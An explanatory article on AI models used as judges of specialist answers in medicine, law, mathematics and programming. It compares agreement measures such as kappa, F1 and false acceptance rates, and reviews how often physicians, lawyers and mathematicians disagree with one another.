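# AI Judges and Domain Experts in Medicine, Law, Mathematics and Code

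## How an AI judge grades specialist work and how its agreement with experts is measured

An AI judge is a language model that grades another system's answer. Developers either prompt a general-purpose model to grade or train a model specifically for grading. The practice took hold with chatbots in 2023 and has since spread to medicine, law, mathematics and programming, mostly because experts are slow and expensive, while machine-written text is fast and cheap to produce. In health care alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 7 studies that used an AI judge in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

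The obvious way to test an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with a specialist's. There are several ways to measure agreement, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### From question to verdict

The judge always receives a question and the answer to grade. It may also receive a reference answer (an answer taken to be correct) and a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted). For a proof, the rubric is a marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared two settings on problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. In one, the judge received only the problem and the candidate proof. In the other, it also received a model solution and a marking scheme with, for instance, one point for a closed-form expression for each digit of a number. Some medical judges also receive clinical guidelines or parts of a patient's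 record.

The judge then returns a verdict, often with reasons. The verdict may be a pass or a fail, a score on a scale (0 to 7 for olympiad proofs), a choice between two answers, or separate decisions on each criterion of a rubric, which a program adds up. A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice with the order reversed and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. Others run the judge repeatedly on the same answer and take the most common grade.

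*FairJudge* (2026) names two uses for an AI judge's verdicts, model evaluation and preference-based alignment. In evaluation, evaluators average the verdicts on a model's answers and report the result as its score. In alignment training, each verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training algorithm pushes the model to increase. Evaluators can tolerate some errors because failing a good answer and passing a bad one cancel out in the average, but these errors don't cancel in training because the algorithm acts on each verdict separately.

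People who commission the grading of specialist work often cannot check the grades themselves. Someone who runs a customer-service chatbot can read fifty graded replies and see whether the grades make sense, but cannot do the same with fifty olympiad proofs. When Ospanov and colleagues built their own test set, they left out the last step of the procedure they followed, a check by non-experts, because the proofs were too specialised. Unless somebody pays experts to regrade a sample, a judge's mistakes in such a field go unnoticed.

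### Preference is not correctness

Much of the early confidence in AI judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 and 58 people compared chatbot replies to 80 questions on writing, roleplay, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of the votes in which neither chose a tie, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%, though these are quoted less often.

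The raters were mostly graduate students, and they chose the reply they preferred. Their choices are a good measure of what people like in a chatbot, but they don't show whether GPT-4 could spot a wrong dose or a gap in a proof. *JudgeBench* (2024) used pairs of answers labeled for objective correctness instead of preference. A GPT-4o judge, which wrote its own reference answer before comparing the two, picked the correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

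Newer judges do far better on those pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on both kinds of material in March and April 2026. On the 2023 preference questions, all 21 scored between 79% and 85%, no higher than GPT-4 three years before. On the correctness pairs, scores ranged from about 65% (Qwen 3 8B) to 96% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.6 just behind Gemini. GPT-4o scored 67% in this test, so part of the rise since 2024 comes from a different set-up. The spread matters more than the rise because it shows that agreement on preferences barely separates strong judges of correctness from weak ones.

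Even the 96% figure needs careful interpretation, because a judge can identify a wrong answer more easily when it is shown beside a correct one. In specialist grading, the judge usually gets a single answer and must decide whether to pass it.

### The measures, on one hundred answers

Take 100 answers, of which experts pass 77 and reject 23. One judge passes everything. A second judge discriminates a little:

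| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Experts reject | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. For the second judge it is 72 + 11 out of 100, or 83%, which is also the median that Li and colleagues found across 13 health-care studies. That is only six points more than the 77% scored by the judge that passes every answer without grading it.

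Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how far the agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own overall pass rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The experts pass 77% of answers and the second judge passes 84%, so by chance both would pass an answer with probability 0.77 × 0.84 and both would fail it with probability 0.23 × 0.16. These add up to a $p_e$ of 0.684, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684), or about 0.46. For the judge that passes everything, $p_e$ is 0.77, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A widely used scale from 1977 calls values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", though its cut-offs are based only on its inventors' opinion.

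The gap between raw agreement and kappa can also overstate the effect of chance. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on the 2023 preference questions exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge they tested, and they attribute this to chance. But their raw figure leaves out ties. With three balanced labels, correcting for chance alone would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they find, so most of the gap must come from the ties.

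F1 looks at one verdict at a time. For a verdict $v$,

$$F1_v = \frac{2a_v}{j_v + e_v}$$

where $a_v$ is the number of answers to which judge and experts both give $v$, $j_v$ the number to which the judge gives it, and $e_v$ the number to which the experts do. (This equals the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) The second judge has an F1 of 144/161, or 0.89, on passes and 22/39, or 0.56, on fails. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.73. The rarer verdict counts as much as the common one, so a judge cannot earn a high macro F1 on the easy majority.

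A hospital or law firm most needs to know how many bad answers get through, which the measures above do not show. The false acceptance rate measures this as the share of expert-rejected answers that the judge passes, here 12 of 23, or 52%. The false rejection rate is the share of expert-approved answers that the judge fails, here 5 of 77, or 6%. The judge therefore passes more than half of the bad answers despite agreeing with the experts 83% of the time. It also overstates the tested system's success rate, putting it at 84% when the experts put it at 77%. If its verdicts were used as a training reward, one reward in seven would go to an answer that experts reject.

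Another advantage of the two error rates is that they do not depend on how many good answers the sample contains. Suppose the second judge keeps the same error rates but grades a better system, whose answers experts pass 95% of the time.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything, 77 good answers | 77% | 0 | 0.44 | 100% | 0% |
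| Second judge, 77 good answers | 83% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 52% | 6% |
| Second judge, 95 good answers | 91% | 0.31 | 0.65 | 52% | 6% |

Raw agreement is higher in the second sample and kappa is lower, even though the judge is the same. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa wherever one label dominates, since a low kappa may reflect a lopsided sample rather than an erratic judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong tool for choosing a judge. It holds that correcting for chance has no point when the truth is known, and that one should instead average the judge's success rates on good and bad answers. For the second judge, this average is 0.71 in either sample. The argument is sound where a test suite or a verified solution settles the matter. In much of medicine and law, though,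 the "truth" is the opinion of other raters, and kappa is still useful for comparing the judge with the experts on the same footing.

Scores on a scale need other measures. Exact agreement treats a 6 against a 7 as just as bad as a 0 against a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement in proportion to its squared size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

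$O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives $i$ while the other gives $j$, $E_{ij}$ is how often chance would produce that pair, and $N$ is the number of possible grades. On the eight-grade olympiad scale, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/49 and a seven-point gap a weight of 1, so near misses are penalized only lightly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge that scored the structure of proposed laws on five levels reached a weighted kappa of 0.84 against human experts. It matched their scores exactly only 66.7% of the time but was within one level 98.5% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether one level separates a pass from a fail.

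Correlation is an even looser measure of agreement, because it tracks whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores and ignores any constant difference between them. A judge that scored every proof two points lower than the experts did would have a perfect correlation of 1 but never give the right grade. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores consistently too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. A high correlation is enough for ranking systems, but not for deciding whether an answer reaches a patient. The average signed difference between judge and expert scores, which Ospanov and colleagues report, at least shows whether a judge is harsh or lenient overall.

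### Agreement among judges

Reliability means that repeated or parallel gradings give the same result, and validity means that the result is right. A judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable but not valid, because it always gives the same result even when the work should fail.

An AI judge can be highly consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts (test–retest reliability 0.992) but favoured one position in the pair by 19 percentage points over an even split. A developer who checked only for consistency would have rated it the best judge tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of the same problem. The other 14 judges that took both tests did not combine the two traits to this degree, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias, so the fault lies in particular models rather than in AI judges generally.

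Agreement between different models is better evidence than a model's agreement with itself, but it is still limited because models learn from similar text and can have the same gaps. Li and colleagues describe how a GPT judge may give high marks to flawed clinical text from a GPT model because neither model can detect the error. This differs from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of its model family, but both raise scores.

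*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, is a mild example of how agreement between AI judges can overstate their agreement with humans. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94, and with the majority of three human annotators at 0.86 and 0.87. The agreement with humans is still high, and the comparison is loose because the first figure covers some 20,500 responses and the others about 1,000.

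In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning in human-rights cases. Their agreement with one another was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles more than two raters, while agreement among the three human annotators was 0.09. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow "a shared model pattern" and not human judgment. That may well be right, but the annotators hardly agreed at all, so their average score is an unreliable standard for any judge. The result does show that the judges' agreement with one another was not evidence that they agreed with people.

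Adding more AI judges does not automatically help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 medical answers, and all four passed more answers than the stricter clinician did. A panel vote cannot remove leniency that all its members share. Requiring a unanimous pass looked better than requiring a majority, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis to test on a larger sample.

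### Which expert the judge should match

A judge's rate of agreement with experts depends on whether it has to match at least one expert or the majority. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, while the same verdicts agreed with the majority of experts on 51%.

A common choice is to score the judge against a consensus of several experts. This can make a judge look better or worse than the experts when it is equally good. Suppose three experts each reach the right verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them then agree on 82% of answers, while their majority verdict is right on 97%. An AI judge that is just as accurate as each expert, and also errs independently, agrees with the majority on 88% of answers. Comparing that 88% with the 82% makes the judge look better than the experts. Requiring it to match the consensus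 perfectly makes it look worse, but every expert would fail that test too. Each expert agrees with the majority on only 91% of answers, and the expert's own vote raises even that figure.

The fair way to compare an AI judge with experts is to hold out one expert, then measure how closely that expert and the judge each agree with the remaining experts. The evaluator repeats this for each expert in turn. If the judge does about as well as the expert it would replace, that is a good argument for using it.

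Several groups now compare a judge's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with one another. Han and colleagues calculated each judge's kappa with three annotators separately and compared the average with the 0.801 that the annotators reached among themselves. Of 54 models, 36 passed a first test on correlation, and 27 of those also came within or above the human range, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. This result is favourable, but the task was fairly easy because the judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference it could see. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also reports a favourable result. GPT-5.4-mini decided whether proposed laws met rubric criteria and reached a kappa of 0.82 with the combined labels of five experts, at the bottom of the 0.82 to 0.91 range for pairs of experts. Across all the scores in that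 study, individual experts agreed with the AI judges at 0.66 to 0.88, so the result does not depend on one lenient expert.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, shows why it is worth testing whether an AI judge could replace a human reviewer, in addition to comparing their average scores. Its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, came within 0.01 points of the blind reviewers' average score. The benchmark then tested whether a judge could replace a randomly drawn reviewer. On solutions written by humans, two of six judges (GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7) passed against the blind reviewers, with a score of 0.60 where 0.50 was enough. The paper does not call this result established because there were so few reviewers. Against the single expert who had created the reference, GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on the human-written solutions, but it scored zero on solutions written by language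 models, which are the answers AI judges are mostly meant to grade.

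## How much experts disagree with one another

BenGER had too few reviewers to establish whether an AI judge could replace one of them. This problem is common because often only two specialists grade each answer, and each grades it only once. Comparing their verdicts shows how often they disagree but rarely why. If two physicians disagree because one misread the answer, an AI judge can do better than that physician, but if they disagree because the question left out the patient's age, there may be no right verdict for the judge to match.

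### Physicians

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a model's reply and decided whether it met a given criterion, for instance on emergency referral. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply judged on one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians passed 77% of what they graded and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

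To find out where the variation in verdicts comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted the model

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average verdict, $a$ is a physician's general leniency, $b$ is how easily replies meet the criterion, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Leniency accounts for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and $\varepsilon$ for the remaining 81.8%.

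The 2.4% is good evidence that a few harsh graders are not distorting the HealthBench data. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. But the 2.4% does not show that physicians share the same standards. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, this variation accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion.

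They interpret the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment and conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". That conclusion doesn't follow from the model, which has no term for the case. Suppose one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, another doesn't, and both physicians pass the first and fail the second. The physicians agree completely, but the model still includes the difference between the two replies in $\varepsilon$.

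The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the remainder is of this kind. If two physicians disagree on a share $D$ of cases, the variance within cases is $D/2$. $D$ is about 0.22, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The other 39% is variation between cases. The criterion explains at most 15.8 points of that variation, so at least 23 of the 81.8 points come from differences between replies that physicians agree about.

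Borgohain and Mariathas quote an intraclass correlation of 0.43 for clinicians on another medical benchmark, MedHELM. (An intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from the answers rather than the raters.) They compare the 0.43 with their 2.4%, which measures leniency. It should be compared with the same 39%, which shows that the two groups of clinicians agree about equally well.

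Subtracting those differences leaves real disagreement. HealthBench has only one verdict per physician per case, so its data cannot show whether a physician held a settled view about a reply or may have skimmed it at the end of a long day. Adding physicians would show how lopsided each split is, but separating opinion from chance would require asking the same physician twice. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this and suggest that chance could make up 20% to 40% of the remaining disagreement. They point to pathologists who reread breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells). Atypia is a notoriously borderline diagnosis, so their estimate is little more than a guess.

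The highest rate at which an AI judge could agree with physicians depends on how their disagreements are spread across cases, and two verdicts per case aren't enough to determine that. Suppose physicians grade independently and a share $m$ of them would give the minority verdict on a case. Two physicians then disagree with probability $2m(1-m)$. The best possible judge always gives the majority verdict, so it disagrees with a random physician with probability $m$. If $m$ is the same for every case, a 22% disagreement rate implies that $m$ is about 0.13 and the best judge agrees with a physician 87% of the time. If physicians are instead unanimous on 56% of cases and evenly split on the other 44%, the best judge agrees with a physician only 78% of the time. These are the two extremes, so a judge that agrees with physicians 78% of the time, as often as they agree with one another, could be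 as good as possible or up to nine points short.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

HealthBench also labels the kind of uncertainty in a user's question, and physicians agreed on these labels in a separate process. Some questions are ambiguous or leave out context, which the user could fix. Others are uncertain because medicine has no firm answer. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of a split (the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split) for questions with a given kind of uncertainty to the odds for questions with none.

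| Question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguity | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Real medical uncertainty makes no apparent difference to how much the physicians disagree, plausibly because they were grading a reply. They can agree that a treatment's benefit is unproven and that the reply should have said so. But when the question omits the patient's age or medication, each physician has to fill the gap, and they may fill it differently. This explanation is untested, and the interval also allows for a small effect of medical uncertainty.

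Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of missing context modest because it explains only about 3% of the variance, which measures how well the missing-context label predicts disagreement on a single case. The overall rate of disagreement matters more to someone designing a benchmark, and the effect on that rate is large. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of these 8,526 cases. If the incomplete questions had caused no more disagreement than the clear ones, the rate would have been about 13%, a reduction of almost a third.

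The estimate assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, but the criteria may be part of the cause. Criteria about whether a reply should seek more context drew more disagreement than any other group (30%), and the reported comparison sorts cases only by type of question, not by criterion.

The claim that better rubrics would not help much has even weaker support. Differences between criteria explain only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure comes from comparing 34 existing criteria. Nobody tested whether physicians agreed more after a criterion was rewritten.

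### Lawyers

The legal studies are far smaller, but they also point to missing context. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2023) gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each Convention article the applicant had invoked, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that led them to it. Across 76 case-article pairs, Cohen's kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

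Comparing highlights word by word is a strict test. Two lawyers may rely on the same fact but mark different sentences that describe it, so the 0.24 probably exaggerates how much the lawyers disagreed. But they also complained that the task didn't specify whether an allegation was the main one or a subsidiary one, or which part of Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, was at issue. Xu and colleagues conclude that this missing legal context was the main source of disagreement.

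More context would not remove all of the disagreement, since the court's own judges work from the case file and still split their votes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) sorts the reasons for these splits into legal sources that support more than one outcome, complicated facts, and contested social or political questions for which the law has no specific answer.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a more recent study, tested two programs that pick out the passages behind a model's prediction that the court will find a violation. The disagreement in the title is between lawyers and software. While training for the evaluation, the lawyers judged whether each extracted passage supported a violation, and their agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for one program and 0.53 for the other. They had already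 worked out their guidelines over twelve pilot decisions, and most of the verdicts were easy. They rejected 308 of 329 passages, many of which were sentence fragments.

For the main evaluation, a single lawyer assessed 30 sets of passages from ten cases. Three older open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B) judged the same sets, and their kappa with the lawyer ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Namazov and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet reliable legal judges. The negative values are bad by any standard, but without a second lawyer we can't tell whether 0.40 is poor or about what another lawyer would have scored. With only 30 sets, the 95% interval for that 0.40 is also wide, from 0.05 to 0.71.

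None of these three studies had lawyers mark complete legal answers, as a law examiner does. The human-rights reasoning study described earlier comes closer, but its annotators barely agreed.

### Mathematicians and teaching assistants

Mathematicians agree much more often on whether a result is correct than on whether the proof contains faulty logic. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several evaluators independently graded 43 questions, giving 144 pairs of gradings. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Their overall grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, were the same in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%, though grades picked at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

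In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders assessed proofs of 11 graduate-level graph theory problems. Five models each answered every problem twice, once directly and once when told to reason step by step. The graders saw a reference solution, scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then converted their own scores to pass or fail. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, served as the AI judge. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

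| Pair | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graders 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Graders 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Graders 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o and each grader | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

The drop from 0.77 to 0.48 for the first two graders reflects a difference of only about six proofs. Each column covers 55 proofs, and at the reported pass rates, 0.77 corresponds to roughly 5 disputed proofs and 0.48 to roughly 11. Some of the disputes must come from the half marks, because each grader decided alone whether a half-right proof should pass.

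Nader and colleagues conclude that graduate proofs still need human graders. Their results for direct answers support this, with an average kappa of 0.68 among the human graders and 0.50 between the human graders and GPT-4o. For step-by-step answers, the averages are 0.61 and 0.57, a difference too small to be conclusive with only 55 proofs.

Teaching assistants in a university course agreed more often, at least in raw percentages. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), one graduate and one undergraduate assistant graded each of 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem. The two chose the same rubric item 86.7% of the time for the quality of the solution and 95.3% of the time for the quality of the writing. Agreement on the solution ranged from 70% on one part to 100% on another.

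An AI judge built on o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistants on 67.3% of solution grades and with the undergraduates on 62.7%. On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the judge agreed with either of them only 33.3% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that the assistants often differed because one had missed an error. The judge often spotted the error but treated it as more serious than they did. It also took marks off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for departing from the instructor's solution. The judge's shortfall therefore came largely from applying different standards from the course staff, who could write theirs down for it.

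### Across occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on realistic work from 44 occupations. The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and expert graders compared finished pieces of work in pairs without knowing which were a model's. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time, according to an online note, *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*.

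The note correctly describes the five-point gap as smaller than the disagreement among the experts themselves, but this comparison makes the grader look better than it should. In a choice between two pieces of work, guessing gives about 50% agreement (less if graders may declare a tie). Against that 50% baseline, the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader 16, about three quarters as far. The grader, itself an OpenAI model, also did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models.

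Both rates were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement rates measured on an older model's work may therefore not hold for a newer model's. The 71% figure combines all the occupations, so it doesn't show whether software developers, for example, agree more often than nurses.

### Vague questions, different standards and mistakes

Experts disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response. Two developers reviewing the same code change may disagree because the request doesn't say what the program should do with an empty file, because one insists on documentation that the other considers unnecessary, or because one overlooks a bug. Running the code can expose the bug, but it cannot settle what the request meant or how much documentation is enough.

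Disagreements caused by mistakes are the easiest to resolve. If experts err independently, a majority vote cancels many of their errors. Discussion works even better because one expert can point out an error and the others can check it. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two mathematics teachers graded 150 pieces of handwritten student work and agreed on about 76%, with a weighted kappa of 0.45. A third teacher settled nearly all of the roughly 36 disputed items, and only 10 to 20 of the 150 seemed open to legitimate disagreement.

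The paper is wrong to infer that a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 may be close to the best a model can do. The teachers' first verdicts contained errors that the third teacher corrected, and a model tested against the corrected grades doesn't have to repeat those errors. Even if it got all 20 contestable items wrong, it could still match the grades on the other 130, which is 87% of the total.

Agreement reached through discussion can reflect deference to a colleague or a machine. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) notes that students often don't press objections to a proof against someone more senior, so a consensus may simply be the senior person's opinion. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the experts who built the ProofBench dataset graded more than 40% of the solutions twice and discussed their differences, but they could consult an AI-generated judgment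 while grading. Two experts who have read the same AI judgment are no longer independent, and they may agree partly because it influenced them both. *QEDBENCH* (2026) handles disputes more safely. It gives each proof to two independent specialists who publish in the relevant field, when it can find two, and sends disagreements to a third.

When experts apply different standards, a vote produces a compromise that may match nobody's practice, and a third expert only adds another standard. It is better to agree on the standard before grading. *Efficiency of Learning from Proof Blocks Versus Writing Proofs* (2022) did this for students' proofs by induction. The researchers graded a few proofs together, revised the rubric where they disagreed, and reached an alpha of 0.82. *Measuring the Impact of Distractors on Student Learning Gains* (2023) reused the rubric with four graders and reached 0.88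 over 20 proofs. These results are close to the best case because proofs by induction have a predictable structure, while a research-level proof does not divide as neatly into seven rubric items.

Sometimes experts have no common standard. Two hospitals may reasonably differ on how readily a reply should send a patient to the emergency department. Measuring a judge's agreement with each hospital is then more useful than measuring its agreement with their average, since each hospital will want to know whether the judge applies that hospital's policy.

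Voting does the most harm when questions are vague. Suppose a question omits the patient's age and 60% of physicians assume an adult. In a panel of 101 physicians, the majority will grade for an adult about 98% of the time. The resulting label looks almost certain but only records a common assumption, and a judge that grades for a child is marked wrong. It's better to repair the question, and Borgohain and Mariathas suggest having physicians flag each combination of reply and criterion that lacks the information needed to grade it. If nobody can repair the question, the evaluator should publish how the experts split and score the judge separately on cases where they were unanimous, because errors there are much harder to excuse.

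A few disagreements remain after all these procedures. Shinichi Mochizuki claims to have proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Peter Scholze claims to have found a gap in the proof. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) argues that peer review cannot settle the matter, because each side can appeal to recognised experts. Writing a computer-checkable version of the proof wouldn't avoid the dispute either, because whoever wrote it would first have to resolve the disputed step.

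## AI judges and physicians on long clinical answers

Two physicians who grade the same reply against the same criterion disagree in more than a fifth of cases, so an AI judge can agree with a physician as often as another physician would and still disagree sometimes. Some judges now come close to that level, mostly when physicians have listed in advance what a good answer contains or when the judge is given a correct answer. Agreement drops when the judge has to infer what a long answer should have included.

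### Grading against physicians' criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each one. A criterion describes something the reply should contain or an error it should avoid. It carries positive points for desirable content and negative points for errors and safety risks. The AI judge, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and decides only whether the reply meets it. A program then calculates

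$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Suppose a case has two desirable items worth 7 and 5 points and one error worth −8. A reply that includes the first item and makes the error scores (7 − 8)/12, or −1/12. A model's overall score is its average over all cases, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

This gives the judge a narrow job, because physicians have already decided what matters and how much. In May 2025, OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians'. From the physicians' HealthBench verdicts described earlier, the macro F1 between two physicians works out at about 0.68, so GPT-4.1 matched a physician about as well as a second physician would have. Neither figure is high, since the second judge in the hundred-answer example above had a macro F1 of 0.73 and still let through more than half of the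 bad answers.

Those verdicts covered 34 general criteria that OpenAI reused across many conversations. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on the case-specific criteria that make up most of a HealthBench rubric. They adapted 79 consultations to Japanese health care. Two physicians independently decided whether a reply met each criterion, and a physician-led review settled their disagreements. Nine judge configurations then graded the same 997 items. The table shows five of the nine configurations. Balanced F1 is closely related to macro F1, and the last column gives the average error in a case's score.

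| Grader | Balanced F1 | Error in case score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no extended reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 0.184 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no extended reasoning | 0.824 | 0.226 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.235 |

All nine configurations had a higher F1 than the physicians had with each other, but as described earlier, this comparison is lopsided because only the judges were measured against the settled labels. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items. Where they disagreed, the settled label matched one of them, so each physician matched the settled labels on about 88% of items on average. The best judge's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 85% agreement, since the two verdicts are about equally common in this set. This second comparison favors the physicians,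 because their votes shaped the labels. The best judges did about as well as a single physician, which is still a good result for the judges, and the top scorer was a mid-sized open-weight model.

Hisada and colleagues also report that judges did better without extended reasoning. Most of the difference comes from Qwen, whose score fell from 0.851 to between 0.820 and 0.825 when it reasoned first. The difference was very small for the other models. Some of the judges' disagreement with physicians is noise, because the main judge changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it regraded the same replies against the same criteria.

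A judge can apply a criterion correctly and still give the wrong score if the criterion is bad. In one consultation about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The original case came from Brazil, and the translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. The reply scored 0.51 on the translated criteria and 0.84 on criteria adapted for Japan. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated criterion on emergency calls and 48 met the adapted one.

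More than a third of the problems that reviewers corrected were already in the original HealthBench, not introduced by translation. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. Studies that measure agreement on whether a reply meets a criterion cannot detect such errors, because the physicians and the judge both apply the criterion as written.

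### Short answers with a reference

The closest like-for-like match between an AI judge and physicians was on much shorter answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built the MedQADE benchmark from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each of its 3,800 questions is a sentence with one gap, which five models filled with a word or a short term. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Nine AI judges did the same in February and March 2026. Both groups could see the flashcard's answer.

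All ten physicians graded a core set of 200 questions. The kappa between one physician and the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. GPT-5.4 Mini came next with 0.616, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327. A majority vote of five models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers picked the best combination on the same questions they used to test it.

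The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it may be as good as a physician or clearly worse. The comparison put Gemini at a slight disadvantage, because it graded every answer, while physicians could skip answers outside their expertise and the calculation excludes the ones they skipped. The judges were small or mid-priced models, mostly running at their lowest reasoning settings, and a flagship model of 2026 might do better.

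A Polish study found a somewhat larger gap with a stronger judge. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice exam questions to make them open-ended. Four models answered the questions, and medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all given the official answers, graded the responses. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.649.

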